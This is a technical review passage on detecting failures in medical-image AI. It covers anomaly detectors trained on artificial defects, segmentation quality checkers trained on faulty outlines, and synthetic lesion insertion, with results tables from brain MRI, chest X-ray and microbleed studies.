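The team trained on brain MRI from 1,113 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project and tested on hospital scans of 285 patients with glioma (a brain tumour) and 28 with stroke. They pooled the predictions of five networks, each trained on one kind of artificial defect and checked on the other four. The pooled predictions had an average precision of 0.762 for glioma pixels (chance was 0.017) and 0.459 for stroke pixels (chance was 0.008). The best earlier detectors in the comparison scored 0.483 for glioma and 0.186 for stroke, even though their developers had used real tumours and strokes to choose how to calculate the anomaly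 score. On chest X-rays, the new detector scored 0.784 at separating 1,000 abnormal films from 1,000 healthy ones, while the best earlier detector trained on artificial defects scored 0.658. The new detector was much worse at locating the abnormalities, scoring 0.211.

One might expect training on more kinds of defect to help. It did for chest X-rays, but not for brains:

| Kinds of defect in training | Glioma pixels, average single network | Glioma pixels, pooled | Chest X-rays, average single network | Chest X-rays, pooled |
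|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.379 | 0.637 | 0.787 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.525 | 0.792 | 0.805 |

Baugh and colleagues suggest that the brain networks became too sensitive. The healthy research scans were much sharper than the hospital scans, so a network sensitive to every irregularity would also flag the difference in sharpness. That is plausible, but the scores of single networks fell by only 0.108, which is less than the standard deviation among networks trained on one kind of defect (0.149). The pooled score fell by more than twice as much. Networks that share most of their training defects probably make many of the same mistakes, so pooling them helps less. A developer who plans to pool several networks may do better to train each one on different defects.

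### The Medical Out-of-Distribution Challenge

Detectors trained on artificial defects became known through a public contest, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Challenge. According to Baugh and colleagues, every winner from 2020 to 2022 had trained on such defects. Entrants in 2022 received 800 healthy brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans that the organisers treated as normal. Their detectors then scored whole scans and individual pixels in a hidden test. Naval Marimont and Tarroni won that year, coming first on whole scans for both body parts and on pixels in the abdomen, but fourth on pixels in the brain. They had tuned their settings only on abdominal scans.

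How useful these wins are to a hospital depends on what the hidden test contained. Naval Marimont and Tarroni describe it as a mixture of healthy scans, scans with natural anomalies and scans with synthetic ones. In their 2025 review, *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, Mahé, Bannier and colleagues describe the challenge's brain data as healthy scans with synthetic anomalies added, and warn that this may inflate scores. The review lists the 2020 edition, so the contents may have changed by 2022.

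Either way, some of the test was artificial, and detectors trained on artificial defects may have an advantage on that part over detectors that learned only what healthy scans look like. The organisers give entrants only total scores, so the winners can't separate their results on disease from those on synthetic defects. This secrecy does prevent anyone from tuning a detector to the test. But the glioma, stroke and chest X-ray results from Baugh's team are better evidence that the approach works on patients.

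### Artificial outliers for a classifier

A developer can also build the detector into the diagnostic model. Suppose the model sorts images into $K$ known classes and gives image $x$ a score $F_k(x)$ for each. A common way to combine these scores is the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{F_k(x)}$$

An image that clearly fits one class, with scores of 8, 1 and 0, has an energy of about -8, while one that fits no class well, with scores of 1, 1 and 0, has an energy of about -1.9. The monitor rejects images whose energy is above a threshold. To widen the gap, the developer trains the model to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to artificial outliers, which stand in for all unfamiliar images.

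*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of making outliers. The first works in the classifier's feature space, where each image is represented by a list of numbers, called features, that the classifier computes just before its final scores. A program fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and samples points from its outer edge, where points are rare, to use as outliers without producing any images. The second corrupts real images so badly that no one could mistake them for ordinary ones, for example by cutting an image into 16 tiles and shuffling them, or by applying a large random filter.

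Both approaches had worked on everyday photographs. The team tested them on ten medical datasets covering skin lesions, blood cells, bowel tissue, retinas and abdominal organs. One test used unfamiliar images of a different type, such as skin photographs given to a blood-cell classifier. The other used mostly images of the same type, from classes the team had held out of training. The table shows AUROC averaged over the ten datasets.

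| Artificial examples used in training | Different type of image | Unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers from feature space | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Outliers from severe corruption | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Outliers from severe corruption, plus familiar examples from feature space | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Narayanaswamy and colleagues conclude that the existing methods are ineffective on medical images. That is fair for feature-space outliers. Their AUROC for unseen classes was below 0.5 on four of the ten datasets, so the detector tended to rate those classes as more familiar than the ones it had trained on. The conclusion is too strong for corruption, which had an AUROC above 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets when the unfamiliar images were of a different type. Corruption failed mainly on unseen classes, where its AUROC was below 0.5 on three datasets. Unseen classes are the better test for hard cases, because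 a detector used on brain scans will encounter many unfamiliar diseases but very few images of another type, such as skin photographs.

Their explanation is that points from the edge of a known class are all fairly similar to that class, so they can't prepare a detector for a completely different type of image. Corrupted images vary much more, but they are too strange to teach the detector much about subtle differences between diseases.

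The team's own method also uses points from the edge of each cloud, but labels them *familiar*. This probably matters because an image at the edge of a class is often an unusual example of a known disease, and a detector that learns to reject such images may draw its boundary in the wrong place. However, the 2022 preprint of *Know Your Space* reports that the classifier accepted too many images when these examples were used without corrupted images to balance them.

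Eight of the ten datasets contain images only 28 pixels wide, too small to show most subtle signs. On the two with larger images, the combined method scored 0.94 for unseen bowel tissue and 0.83 for unseen skin images.

### Drawing lesions before the image exists

Patches and corruptions alter a finished image, so a detector trained on them learns what healthy tissue looks like on only one type of scan. This is a serious limitation in MRI, where the same brain looks very different depending on the scanner's settings. T1 scans show fluid as dark and white matter as bright, while T2 scans show fluid as bright. FLAIR scans resemble T2 scans but suppress the fluid, so many lesions stand out as bright spots. Most brain anomaly detectors therefore need a separate model for each type of scan.

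PathoDraw, which Roberts, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection*, developed at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, avoids this by adding the lesion before there is an image. It starts from a label map, a three-dimensional grid that records which of 56 structures each point of a healthy head belongs to. The team had 1,033 of these, all from young adults. Software had produced the maps from real scans, but the scans themselves play no part in training. For each training example, the program does the following:

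1. It picks a label map and randomly rotates, stretches and warps it.
2. It draws a lesion in one of three broad patterns: a local mass anywhere in the brain (like a tumour), damage in an area fed by a blood vessel (like a stroke), or damage in the white matter beside the fluid-filled ventricles. In 28% of examples it draws more than one pattern.
3. It cuts the lesion's irregular outline from smooth random noise, and often pushes the surrounding tissue aside, as a growing tumour would.
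4. It gives every structure a random brightness and turns the map into an image, with random blur, noise, slice thickness and uneven lighting.
5. It makes a second image with the same random settings but no lesion.

The difference between the two images shows exactly where the lesion is and how much brighter or darker it makes the scan. The network learns to use the first image to predict both this difference and the healthy anatomy under the lesion.

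Random brightness is the important step. In one example white matter may be bright and fluid dark, as on T1, and in the next it may be the other way round. The network can't rely on any fixed brightness, so it has to learn relationships between tissues. For many lesions, the program mixes the brightness of the original tissue with that of fluid or grey matter:

$$\mu_{\text{lesion}} = (1-f)\,\mu_{\text{tissue}} + f\,\mu_{\text{fluid}}$$

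Suppose $f = 0.8$. If white matter has a brightness of 160 and fluid 40, the lesion has a brightness of 64 and looks dark. If white matter is 80 and fluid is 200, the same lesion has a brightness of 176 and looks bright. A hole left by an old stroke changes brightness in much the same way on real scans, because it fills with fluid.

Earlier generators also added lesions to label maps, but they needed data from real disease. One of them, UNA, grows lesions using the equations for how a dye drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. It starts some lesions from outlines of real strokes and includes real stroke scans in its training, so Roberts and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

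### What the drawn lesions added

The team tested one network on real patients from four collections, none of which had supplied training data. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same healthy label maps without lesions. The table gives the Dice score for each and published scores for Disyre, a later detector by Naval Marimont and others. Disyre learns to repair defects painted onto healthy scans and uses a separate model for each scan type. PRES is a swelling of the brain, and its 43 scans came from a hospital archive.

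| Disease and scan type | With drawn lesions | Without | Disyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.369 | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| Glioma, T1 | 0.537 | 0.228 | 0.274 |
| Glioma, T2 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.646 |
| Glioma, FLAIR | 0.622 | 0.494 | not tested |
| White matter lesions, T1 | 0.229 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| White matter lesions, FLAIR | 0.259 | 0.255 | not tested |
| PRES, FLAIR | 0.225 | 0.205 | not tested |

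Drawn lesions doubled the score for stroke and more than doubled it for glioma on T1. For white matter lesions on FLAIR, the gain was 0.004, which could be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues don't give a single reason for the difference, but the design of the comparison suggests one.

The network without lesions still knows which tissue each point should belong to. To get an anomaly score from it, the team measured how far each point's brightness $x$ lies from the median for its tissue:

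$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme points can't distort much. Suppose white matter has a median of 100 and a MAD of 4. A bright lesion at 140 scores 6.7 and is obvious. A faint one at 92 scores -1.3, well within the normal range. White matter lesions are typically bright on FLAIR, so this simple calculation already finds them and the drawn lesions add little. On T1, the same patients' lesions are faint, and the drawn lesions raised the detector's score from 0.072 to 0.229.

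The two networks also share a weakness that keeps both scores low on FLAIR. The program gives all the fluid in an image one average brightness, but a real ventricle is darker in the middle than at its walls. PathoDraw wrongly marks the dark middle as disease, which accounts for most of its false alarms on the white matter and PRES scans. The fault is in the synthetic healthy tissue, so drawing better lesions won't fix it. An earlier improvement to the fluid had a large effect. Making it dark in half the training images, as it is on T1 and FLAIR, raised Dice for white matter lesions on FLAIR by 0.127, averaged over two training runs.

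### Drawn lesions or pasted patches?

Roberts and colleagues also trained their network on real healthy scans with pasted patches. Training on patches gave higher scores than training on drawn lesions for glioma, on both T1 (0.585 against 0.539) and T2 (0.676 against 0.653). Training on drawn lesions gave higher scores for stroke (0.336 against 0.261) and for white matter lesions on T1 (0.239 against 0.075). These scores differ slightly from those in the table because the team used all available patients.

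The paper's explanation is that much of a tumour on these scans looks like nearly normal tissue in the wrong place, which is also how a pasted patch looks. Stroke cavities and white matter lesions have a brightness that is abnormal for their location, and a patch of healthy tissue rarely reproduces it. Drawn lesions also did much better than patches on FLAIR, but that comparison is unfair to the patches because the healthy scans used with them included no FLAIR. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of disease could reasonably train on both kinds of defect, though the team didn't test a mixture.

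Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that PathoDraw can only detect conditions that resemble something its generator can draw. They tested a version with the patterns for diffuse damage and brain shrinkage switched off, so there is no reason to expect it to flag dementia. The generator also makes every lesion differ from its surroundings by at least about one standard deviation of local brightness, so that the network never has to find an invisible one. This is sensible for training, but it leaves out the faintest lesions, which are among the hardest for any reader to detect.

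### Thresholds chosen on the test

The Dice scores in the table are upper limits. A detector gives each point a continuous score, and someone has to choose the level at which a point counts as abnormal. For each collection, Roberts and colleagues chose the level that gave the best average Dice on the test patients. They disclosed this and did it to match the published benchmark. A hospital looking for unknown disease couldn't choose the level this way, because it would have no outlined cases to test against.

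The team also set the threshold on healthy older adults, which is closer to what a hospital could do. The results depend heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. When up to 0.82% of a healthy scan may be flagged, PathoDraw scores 0.364 for stroke and 0.423 for glioma on T1. At a limit of 0.12%, the rate Disyre achieves, PathoDraw falls to 0.269 and 0.160, while Disyre scores 0.384 and 0.264. The older method, Disyre, is therefore better when false alarms have to be rare.

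In a brain of about 1.3 litres, 0.82% is roughly 11 ml of healthy tissue flagged by mistake. The median stroke in the test was 5 ml. At that setting, the volume wrongly flagged in a typical healthy person would be larger than the damage in many stroke patients. Even the stricter limit allows about 1.6 ml.

### Small lesions and older patients

These comparisons come from *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025), a benchmark of six detectors trained on scans of nearly 3,000 healthy people aged 6 to 89 and tested on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and white matter lesions. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65. Disyre, which trains on artificial defects, did best overall. This is good evidence that such training helps, since most of the other detectors learned from healthy scans alone.

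But every detector, including Disyre, did worse as lesions got smaller. Some of the decline comes from the Dice score, which penalises errors on small lesions more heavily. The choice of threshold also mattered most for small lesions, so scores that depend on the best possible threshold especially overstate performance on them. The scoping review by Mahé and colleagues found a similar pattern in 33 studies of detectors that learn to redraw a scan as if it were healthy. Dice scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75 and were typically higher for large tumours than for small or scattered damage. The reviewers caution that the studies differ too much to attribute this difference firmly to the disease. Ten of the 33 had also tuned their thresholds after training to maximise Dice.

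Frotscher and colleagues found that training on additional healthy scans hardly helps. Most of their detectors did about as well with 3% of the training data. False alarms in healthy people in their study increased with age and were more common in men. The age effect is a particular concern for the brain detectors from Baugh's and Roberts's teams, which learned normal anatomy from young adults, because most strokes happen to older people. Disyre had some of the smallest differences between groups, but it lost accuracy on large strokes when the scans came from unfamiliar scanners.

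### What the scores mean for a working monitor

A monitor has to decide whether to send a whole scan to a radiologist, and a Dice score doesn't measure how often it would decide correctly. The chest X-ray test by Baugh and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, with an AUROC of 0.766 for whole films. If the scores of healthy and abnormal films both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy films would catch about 40% of abnormal ones. If 50 films in 1,000 were abnormal, the monitor would catch 20 of them, miss 30, and raise 95 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right. The average precision of 0.784 makes the monitor look more accurate than this because half the films in that test were abnormal.

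Even this calculation counts all abnormal films equally, but a monitor is useful only if it catches the ones that the diagnostic model gets wrong. Baugh's and Roberts's teams tested their detectors without a diagnostic model to monitor. A detector and a diagnostic model may miss the same abnormalities. Many of the bleeds that the commercial software missed in Geneva were tiny, and small lesions are also the ones that anomaly detectors miss most. The comparison is loose because that software read CT rather than MRI, but a hospital could check for shared failures by running a detector on the scans its diagnostic model has already misread.

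The unseen-class test by Narayanaswamy and colleagues is closer to a detector's real job, because a classifier is bound to be wrong about a disease it has no label for. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on skin images. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about half of the unfamiliar images while rejecting one in ten familiar images. The unfamiliar images included photographs of healthy skin, which may be easier to spot than a rare disease.

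## Deliberately faulty outlines for segmentation checkers

An anomaly detector receives only the scan, so it can't detect whether the diagnostic model processed it correctly. A segmentation checker also receives the model's outline, and predicts either the outline's Dice score or which pixels are wrong. It has no expert outline for comparison, so it must estimate how well the model's outline fits the scan. Training it to do this requires many bad outlines with known scores.

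### From a damaged outline to a training label

Suppose an expert's outline of a small organ is a square 10 pixels wide, which covers 100 pixels. A program shifts it two pixels to the right, so 80 pixels still overlap the original:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 80}{100 + 100} = 0.80$$

The developer gives the checker the scan and the shifted outline, with 0.80 as the correct answer. If the checker predicts 0.90, training adjusts it to reduce the error. Trimming one pixel from every edge (erosion) leaves 64 pixels and scores 0.78. Cutting a two-pixel strip off one side leaves 80 pixels and scores 0.89.

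The same two-pixel shift lowers the score less for a larger organ. A square 40 pixels wide still scores 0.95 after the shift, so a developer who wants a full range of scores has to distort the outlines of large organs more.

The type of fault probably matters too. A shifted outline keeps its shape, so the checker can find the fault only by comparing the outline with the scan. A hole or a ragged edge is obvious from the outline alone, so a checker trained mostly on those could learn to judge shapes and ignore the scan.

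### Letting a model make the mistakes

It is easy to add errors to expert outlines, but someone has to choose which errors to add. *Informing selection of performance metrics for medical image segmentation evaluation* (2022) describes a tool with ten simulated observers, whose tumour outlines are off-centre, spiky, too large or too small. These imitate human errors, but a segmentation model may make different ones.

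The alternative is to get bad outlines from a model. A developer can stop training early, withhold some of the input, use a weak model, or run a good model on corrupted scans. *TMS-Net* (2022) does the last of these for the heart, partly with noise designed to spoil the outline while leaving the anatomy visible. Stronger noise gives worse outlines, so one trained model can produce outlines of widely varying quality.

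In *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018) used a weak model to produce faulty outlines. They took 4,882 manually outlined heart MRI scans from the UK Biobank and outlined them again with a random forest, which classifies each pixel by passing it through many decision trees. Cutting the trees off at different depths gave outlines from very poor to good. The team then kept 1,610 outlines from each tenth of the Dice range so that good ones wouldn't dominate.

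A network trained on 12,880 of the 16,100 outlines predicted the Dice score of the whole heart with an average error of 0.03. It classified outlines as above or below 0.7 with 97% accuracy, in a fraction of a second. But the outlines came from fewer than 5,000 hearts, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each patient's outlines together when dividing them into training and test sets. If the team split them at random, most of the test hearts also appeared in training.

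Manual outlines are the expensive part, so Robinson and colleagues also tried doing without them by training a second network on estimated scores instead of true ones. The estimates came from an older method, reverse classification accuracy, which treats the outline under test as correct, uses it to outline 100 reference scans that have expert outlines, and takes the best resulting score. The method takes 11 minutes per scan. The second network's average error was 0.14.

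Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024), in *QCResUNet*, made faulty brain tumour outlines in several ways. They trained two kinds of segmentation network seven times each, with different combinations of the four usual MRI scan types, slowing the training down and saving outlines along the way. They also rotated, resized, shifted and warped the experts' outlines. This gave about 98,000 training outlines from 667 patients. The checker predicts Dice and maps the errors.

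The table shows the correlation between predicted and true Dice, the checker's average error, and the correlation for a rival method based on the segmentation model's uncertainty.

| Test outlines | Correlation, checker | Average error, checker | Correlation, model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, familiar segmentation networks | 0.968 | 0.064 | 0.784 |
| Same dataset, unfamiliar network | 0.962 | 0.062 | 0.762 |
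| 40 patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 0.964 | 0.060 | 0.703 |
| 175 patients from Washington University | 0.912 | 0.087 | 0.617 |

Robinson and colleagues had warned that their checker was prone to learning the particular errors of random forests. The second row is encouraging because Qiu's checker, trained on outlines from two kinds of network, did just as well on outlines from a third. Its performance therefore isn't tied to the errors of one model. The last two rows use external patients, but the team made those outlines by the same method as the training outlines.

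### Do these errors resemble real ones?

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* criticises testing on artificial outlines because they may emphasise failures that would never occur in practice. Its examples of real failures include a network that outlined masses beyond the kidneys. They also include heart outlines with stray pieces that belonged to no part of the heart, which shifting or eroding a correct outline never produces.

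The mix of good and bad outlines is also unrealistic, which inflates correlations. Suppose a checker's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation between predicted and true scores is about 0.94. If the true scores come from a working model and cluster around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation drops to about 0.45. Robinson's and Qiu's teams both tested on evenly spread scores.

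*SegQC* (Specktor-Fadida, Ben-Sira and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test of a checker that marks errors in MRI outlines of fetuses. For training, the researchers had a segmentation network outline each scan repeatedly after flips, rotations and changes of contrast, which produced slightly different mistakes each time. For testing, they used outlines that annotators had corrected by hand, so a deployed model had made the errors and a person had thought them worth fixing.

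On 45 scans of the fetal body, the checker found 77% of the errors larger than 100 mm², and 48% of the regions it marked were real errors. These figures count a match when the checker's box overlaps the box around the true error by at least 5%. Requiring 20% overlap lowers them to 53% and 32%. An annotator could use the marked regions as places to look, but would still need to check the rest of the scan. The checker's Dice estimates were off by only 0.008 on average, but their correlation with true Dice was 0.69 because nearly all the outlines were good.

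None of this directly measures how closely the synthetic errors resemble real failures. A simple way to measure it would be to train three versions of the same checker, one on eroded outlines, one on half-trained models' outlines and one on corrupted scans, and test them all on one deployed model's real failures.

### Asking several models instead

A developer can also do without deliberately faulty outlines. Five segmentation networks, trained from different random starting points, each outline the scan, and the developer averages the Dice scores between all ten pairs of outlines. If the average is low, a person should look at the scan. Zenk and colleagues, who wrote the benchmark, compared this pairwise Dice with a trained checker and several other methods.

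A monitor scores better on their measure if it rejects the worst outlines first. Suppose three outlines have Dice scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so their errors (1 minus Dice) are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A perfect monitor ranks them in that order, from most to least reliable. The average error is then 0.10 if the hospital keeps only the top-ranked outline, 0.15 if it keeps the top two and 0.30 if it keeps all three. The mean of these three averages is about 0.18, whereas a monitor that reverses the order gets 0.43. The table gives this figure multiplied by 100, so lower is better. All three methods rated the same outlines, which came from the five networks combined.

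| Dataset | Training scans | Disagreement among five networks | Trained checker | Average pixel uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 235 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Brain tumour, single slices | 939 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Heart | 190 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| Kidney tumour | 367 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Covid lung damage | 160 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Prostate | 26 | 23.0 | 30.2 | 23.4 |

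The disagreement measure performed best on every dataset. The trained checker nearly matched it on brain and kidney tumours, but did much worse on Covid and the prostate, where most of the test scans came from hospitals not in the training data. On the prostate, where it had only 26 training scans, it did worse than simply averaging the networks' uncertainty over all pixels.

Qiu and colleagues' checker easily beat the uncertainty method, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies compared different things. The uncertainty method in Qiu's study ran one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, then used a second model, rather than pairwise Dice, to convert the resulting uncertainty map into a Dice score. The benchmark's checker was trained on a limited set of errors. These came from the networks' own outlines of validation scans, some of them shifted or resized, without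 any balancing of good and bad outlines. Zenk and colleagues accept that balancing might have helped. Testing a checker trained Qiu's way against pairwise Dice on real failures would be more informative than either study.

A trained checker may not be much more useful even when it predicts Dice better. Specktor-Fadida and colleagues compared their checker with a measure of how much one network's outlines disagreed across flipped and rotated copies of the same scan. For the fetal body, the checker's correlation with true Dice was 0.69, against 0.23 for disagreement. But when they used each method to decide which scans to correct first, the results were nearly the same.

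Disagreement also rises when scans are poor. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), simulated blur raised disagreement among three networks by about 31%, while a single network's confidence hardly changed. Several networks are not always needed, however. Running one network ten times with random parts switched off and taking the pairwise Dice between the resulting outlines came second overall in the benchmark. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) reports another single-network method, based on sensitivity to context, that matched three networks at detecting failures (an average AUROC of 0.873 against 0.872). On its largest test, though, the three networks were better at deciding which outlines to keep.

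The case for a trained checker is strongest when a commercial product gives the hospital one outline and no access to the model, but even then there are alternatives. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that need no trained checker. One of them measures how far the outline's shape lies from those in a labelled reference set. Both were competitive with pairwise Dice on prostate and hippocampus MRI from several sites.

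Monitoring disagreement between networks can also miss errors. In the kidney example, all five networks agreed on the wrong region, so there was no disagreement for the monitor to detect. A separately trained checker might catch some of these errors, which is an argument for using both. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) feeds the image, the outline and maps of the model's uncertainty into one checker, and reports a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and true quality on photographs of skin lesions.

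### Errors a trained checker misses

A neat outline of the wrong structure is especially hard to catch. If a model outlines the vertebra below the one it was supposed to outline, the shape is right and the edges fit the scan, but the true Dice score is close to 0.

In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a checker for 142 structures on CT. The training data were four million pairs of image slices and outlines, with the outlines produced by a segmentation network saved at ten stages of its training. Giving the checker the structure's name as text raised the correlation between its scores and true Dice from 0.80 to 0.85, and further changes to the training raised it to 0.90. On another dataset, the correlations for artificially eroded and expanded outlines were 0.85 and 0.78.

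Including the vertebra's name in the input allows the checker to detect an outline of the wrong vertebra, but it still needs training examples of this error. Small shifts and erosion don't produce them, and a half-trained network produces them only by chance. A developer could create them deliberately by pairing a correct outline of one vertebra with its neighbour's name and a score of 0. Chen and colleagues don't describe doing this.

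These checkers also struggle to detect small differences between good outlines. Robinson and colleagues say that their checker can't confidently separate two outlines of similar quality, and Qiu's error maps got worse as the outlines got better. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use a checker to improve an outline, though it matters little to a hospital that only wants to reject very bad ones.

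In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write segmentation programs and then revise the outlines of individual patients. When the agents could only look at their own work, they rescued 30% of failed outlines (those with a Dice below 0.5). When the researchers told them the true Dice after each revision, they rescued 85%. In another experiment, each agent first spent an hour training its own checker on real predictions and artificially damaged outlines, then used it to guide the revisions. In the median run, the checker closed none of the gap between agents that only looked at their own work and agents that were told the true Dice. Cao and colleagues conclude that without an expert outline, the agents can identify which cases are hard but can't tell whether a revision has made an outline better or worse.

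A checker trained to predict the Dice score can miss serious errors that barely lower it. Suppose a patient has a 10 ml tumour and a separate one of 0.5 ml, and the model outlines the first perfectly but misses the second. The Dice score is 20/20.5, or about 0.98, and a checker that correctly predicts this score still won't alert the hospital to the second tumour. Qiu and colleagues tested their checker only on single objects and list multiple lesions as future work. A checker that marks errors pixel by pixel could in principle flag the missed tumour, but only if its training included small lesions that a model had left out.

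## Inserted lesions for small and faint disease

A developer can produce a missed tumour like that one on purpose by using software to insert a small second tumour into a scan that already has a correct outline. The outline then misses a tumour of known size and location. So far, though, researchers have mainly used inserted lesions to train diagnostic models.

Inserting lesions suits subtle disease because the developer chooses each lesion's size and faintness and knows exactly where it is. In real cases, experts can label only the faint lesions they notice. If the host scan is real, the model also has to distinguish the lesion from real blood vessels, noise and normal variation in anatomy.

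### Three ways to insert a lesion

Physical simulation creates the patient as well as the lesion. Sizikova and colleagues describe the components for mammograms (breast X-rays):

1. A program builds a random digital breast from skin, fat, ducts and blood vessels.
2. It grows a mass of a chosen size and density inside the breast.
3. It simulates X-ray photons passing through the tissue to a model of the detector, which produces a noisy image.

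Simulating the whole scan gives up the real surroundings, but it lets the developer change settings that nobody could change in a patient. Sizikova and colleagues show one simulated breast at five X-ray doses, with the lowest a fifth of the highest. *Beyond Fidelity* (2026) describes simulated head CT scans with and without the injected dye that brightens blood vessels.

Blending changes only a small part of a real scan. Hsu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation*, used it to add microbleeds, which are deposits left by tiny leaks from the brain's blood vessels and look like dark dots on some types of MRI. The program picks a random point in a brain without microbleeds and draws an ellipsoid there, typically 3.6 mm across. It measures the brightness of the surrounding tissue and subtracts a chosen contrast to set the bleed's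 brightness. Then it blends the bleed into the scan with a soft edge, using the same weighted average used for the foreign patches that train anomaly detectors. The bleed's weight at the centre is typically 0.95.

A smooth edge around the inserted lesion matters most when there are few scans. *Self-supervised Brain Lesion Generation for Effective Data Augmentation of Medical Images* (2024) inserted lesions directly, which left visible seams. A model trained on these lesions did better than one trained on real lesions on a stroke dataset with 655 scans, but worse on a multiple sclerosis dataset with 33 scans. Removing the seams with a form of Poisson blending raised the scores on both datasets.

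The third method is to erase part of a healthy scan and have a generative model, usually a diffusion model, fill the hole with a tumour that fits its surroundings. The hole sets the tumour's size and position. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) takes the hole shapes from real kidney tumours, anchors each one at a random point on the kidney's surface, and excludes positions that overlap other organs.

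A generative model can produce tumours with more natural texture than an ellipsoid, but the developer has less control over how faint they are. *SynBT* (2025), which generates breast tumours, acknowledges that its texture is hard to control and that it places tumours at random within the glandular tissue. The reduced control is a drawback for faint disease, where developers insert lesions in large part to control contrast exactly.

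### Setting the difficulty

A simple formula from signal detection theory shows how size and contrast combine. Suppose a lesion is brighter than the tissue around it by $C$, covers $n$ pixels, and sits in noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging over the lesion reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the detectability is

$$d' = \frac{C\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

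A lesion 10 units brighter than its surroundings, with noise of 20 units per pixel, has a detectability of $10 \times 10/20 = 5$ if it covers 100 pixels and $10 \times 5/20 = 2.5$ if it covers 25. A detector that knows the lesion's exact shape and position would have an AUROC above 0.999 in the first case and about 0.96 in the second.

A developer can solve the formula for the contrast that gives a chosen detectability. The 25-pixel lesion needs a contrast of 20 to be as detectable as the larger one, or 6 to be hard to detect, with a detectability of 1.5. The developer could then generate lesions at several levels of difficulty and record the level at which the model starts to miss them.

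These figures overstate the detector's performance, because in practice it has to search for the lesion. A slice of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10,000 non-overlapping positions for a 25-pixel lesion. A detector that checks them all needs a threshold of about four standard deviations of the averaged noise to limit false alarms to roughly one every three slices. At that threshold, it catches 84% of lesions with a detectability of 5 but only 7% of those with a detectability of 2.5.

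The formula also ignores correlation between neighbouring pixels, which is common in CT. If every block of four pixels has the same noise, the 100-pixel lesion contains only 25 independent measurements, and its detectability drops from 5 to 2.5. A more basic problem is that something other than noise often hides a lesion. For example, a blood vessel seen end-on can look just like a microbleed, however little noise the scan has.

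PathoDraw, Roberts and colleagues' lesion-drawing program for anomaly detectors, uses a different rule. For many of its lesions, it picks a number $k$ between 1 and 2.5 and keeps the contrast between $k$ and $2k$ times the variation in the surrounding tissue. This improves on the formula because that variation includes anatomy as well as noise. But the rule ignores size, so it allows large lesions that are very easy to detect. With independent noise, a contrast of one standard deviation gives a detectability of 5 over 25 pixels and 20 over 400 pixels.

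Inserted lesions can look real without being hard to find. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician read emission tomography scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The physician found 26 of the 30 inserted lesions but could not tell them from real ones (AUROC 0.49, interval 0.34 to 0.64). A model would learn little about faint disease from most lesions like these.

Inserted lesions can also be too large. *Stationary CT Imaging of Intracranial Hemorrhage with Diffusion Posterior Sampling Reconstruction* (2024) inserted brain bleeds of 0.5 to 17 ml to test a method of producing CT images. A round bleed of 0.5 ml is almost 10 mm across, but many of the bleeds that the Geneva software missed measured 2 to 5 mm. A developer who reused that size range to train a detector would leave out the small bleeds it most needed.

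### Microbleeds in real patients

Hsu and colleagues give the clearest results by lesion size. They trained one copy of a small standard network on 78 real scans containing 687 microbleeds. A second copy was trained on 75 scans from patients without microbleeds, with five synthetic ones inserted into each scan, and a third on both sets. They tested all three on 52 other scans from the same hospital, half of them with microbleeds (171 in total). The table shows the percentage of microbleeds that each network found.

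| Volume of bleed | Real training | Synthetic training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 mm³ | 68.0 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| 15 to 25 mm³ | 87.1 | 78.3 | 91.3 |
| 25 to 40 mm³ | 89.3 | 81.7 | 89.2 |
| Over 40 mm³ | 95.1 | 77.8 | 96.7 |
| All | 85.4 | 74.9 | 87.7 |
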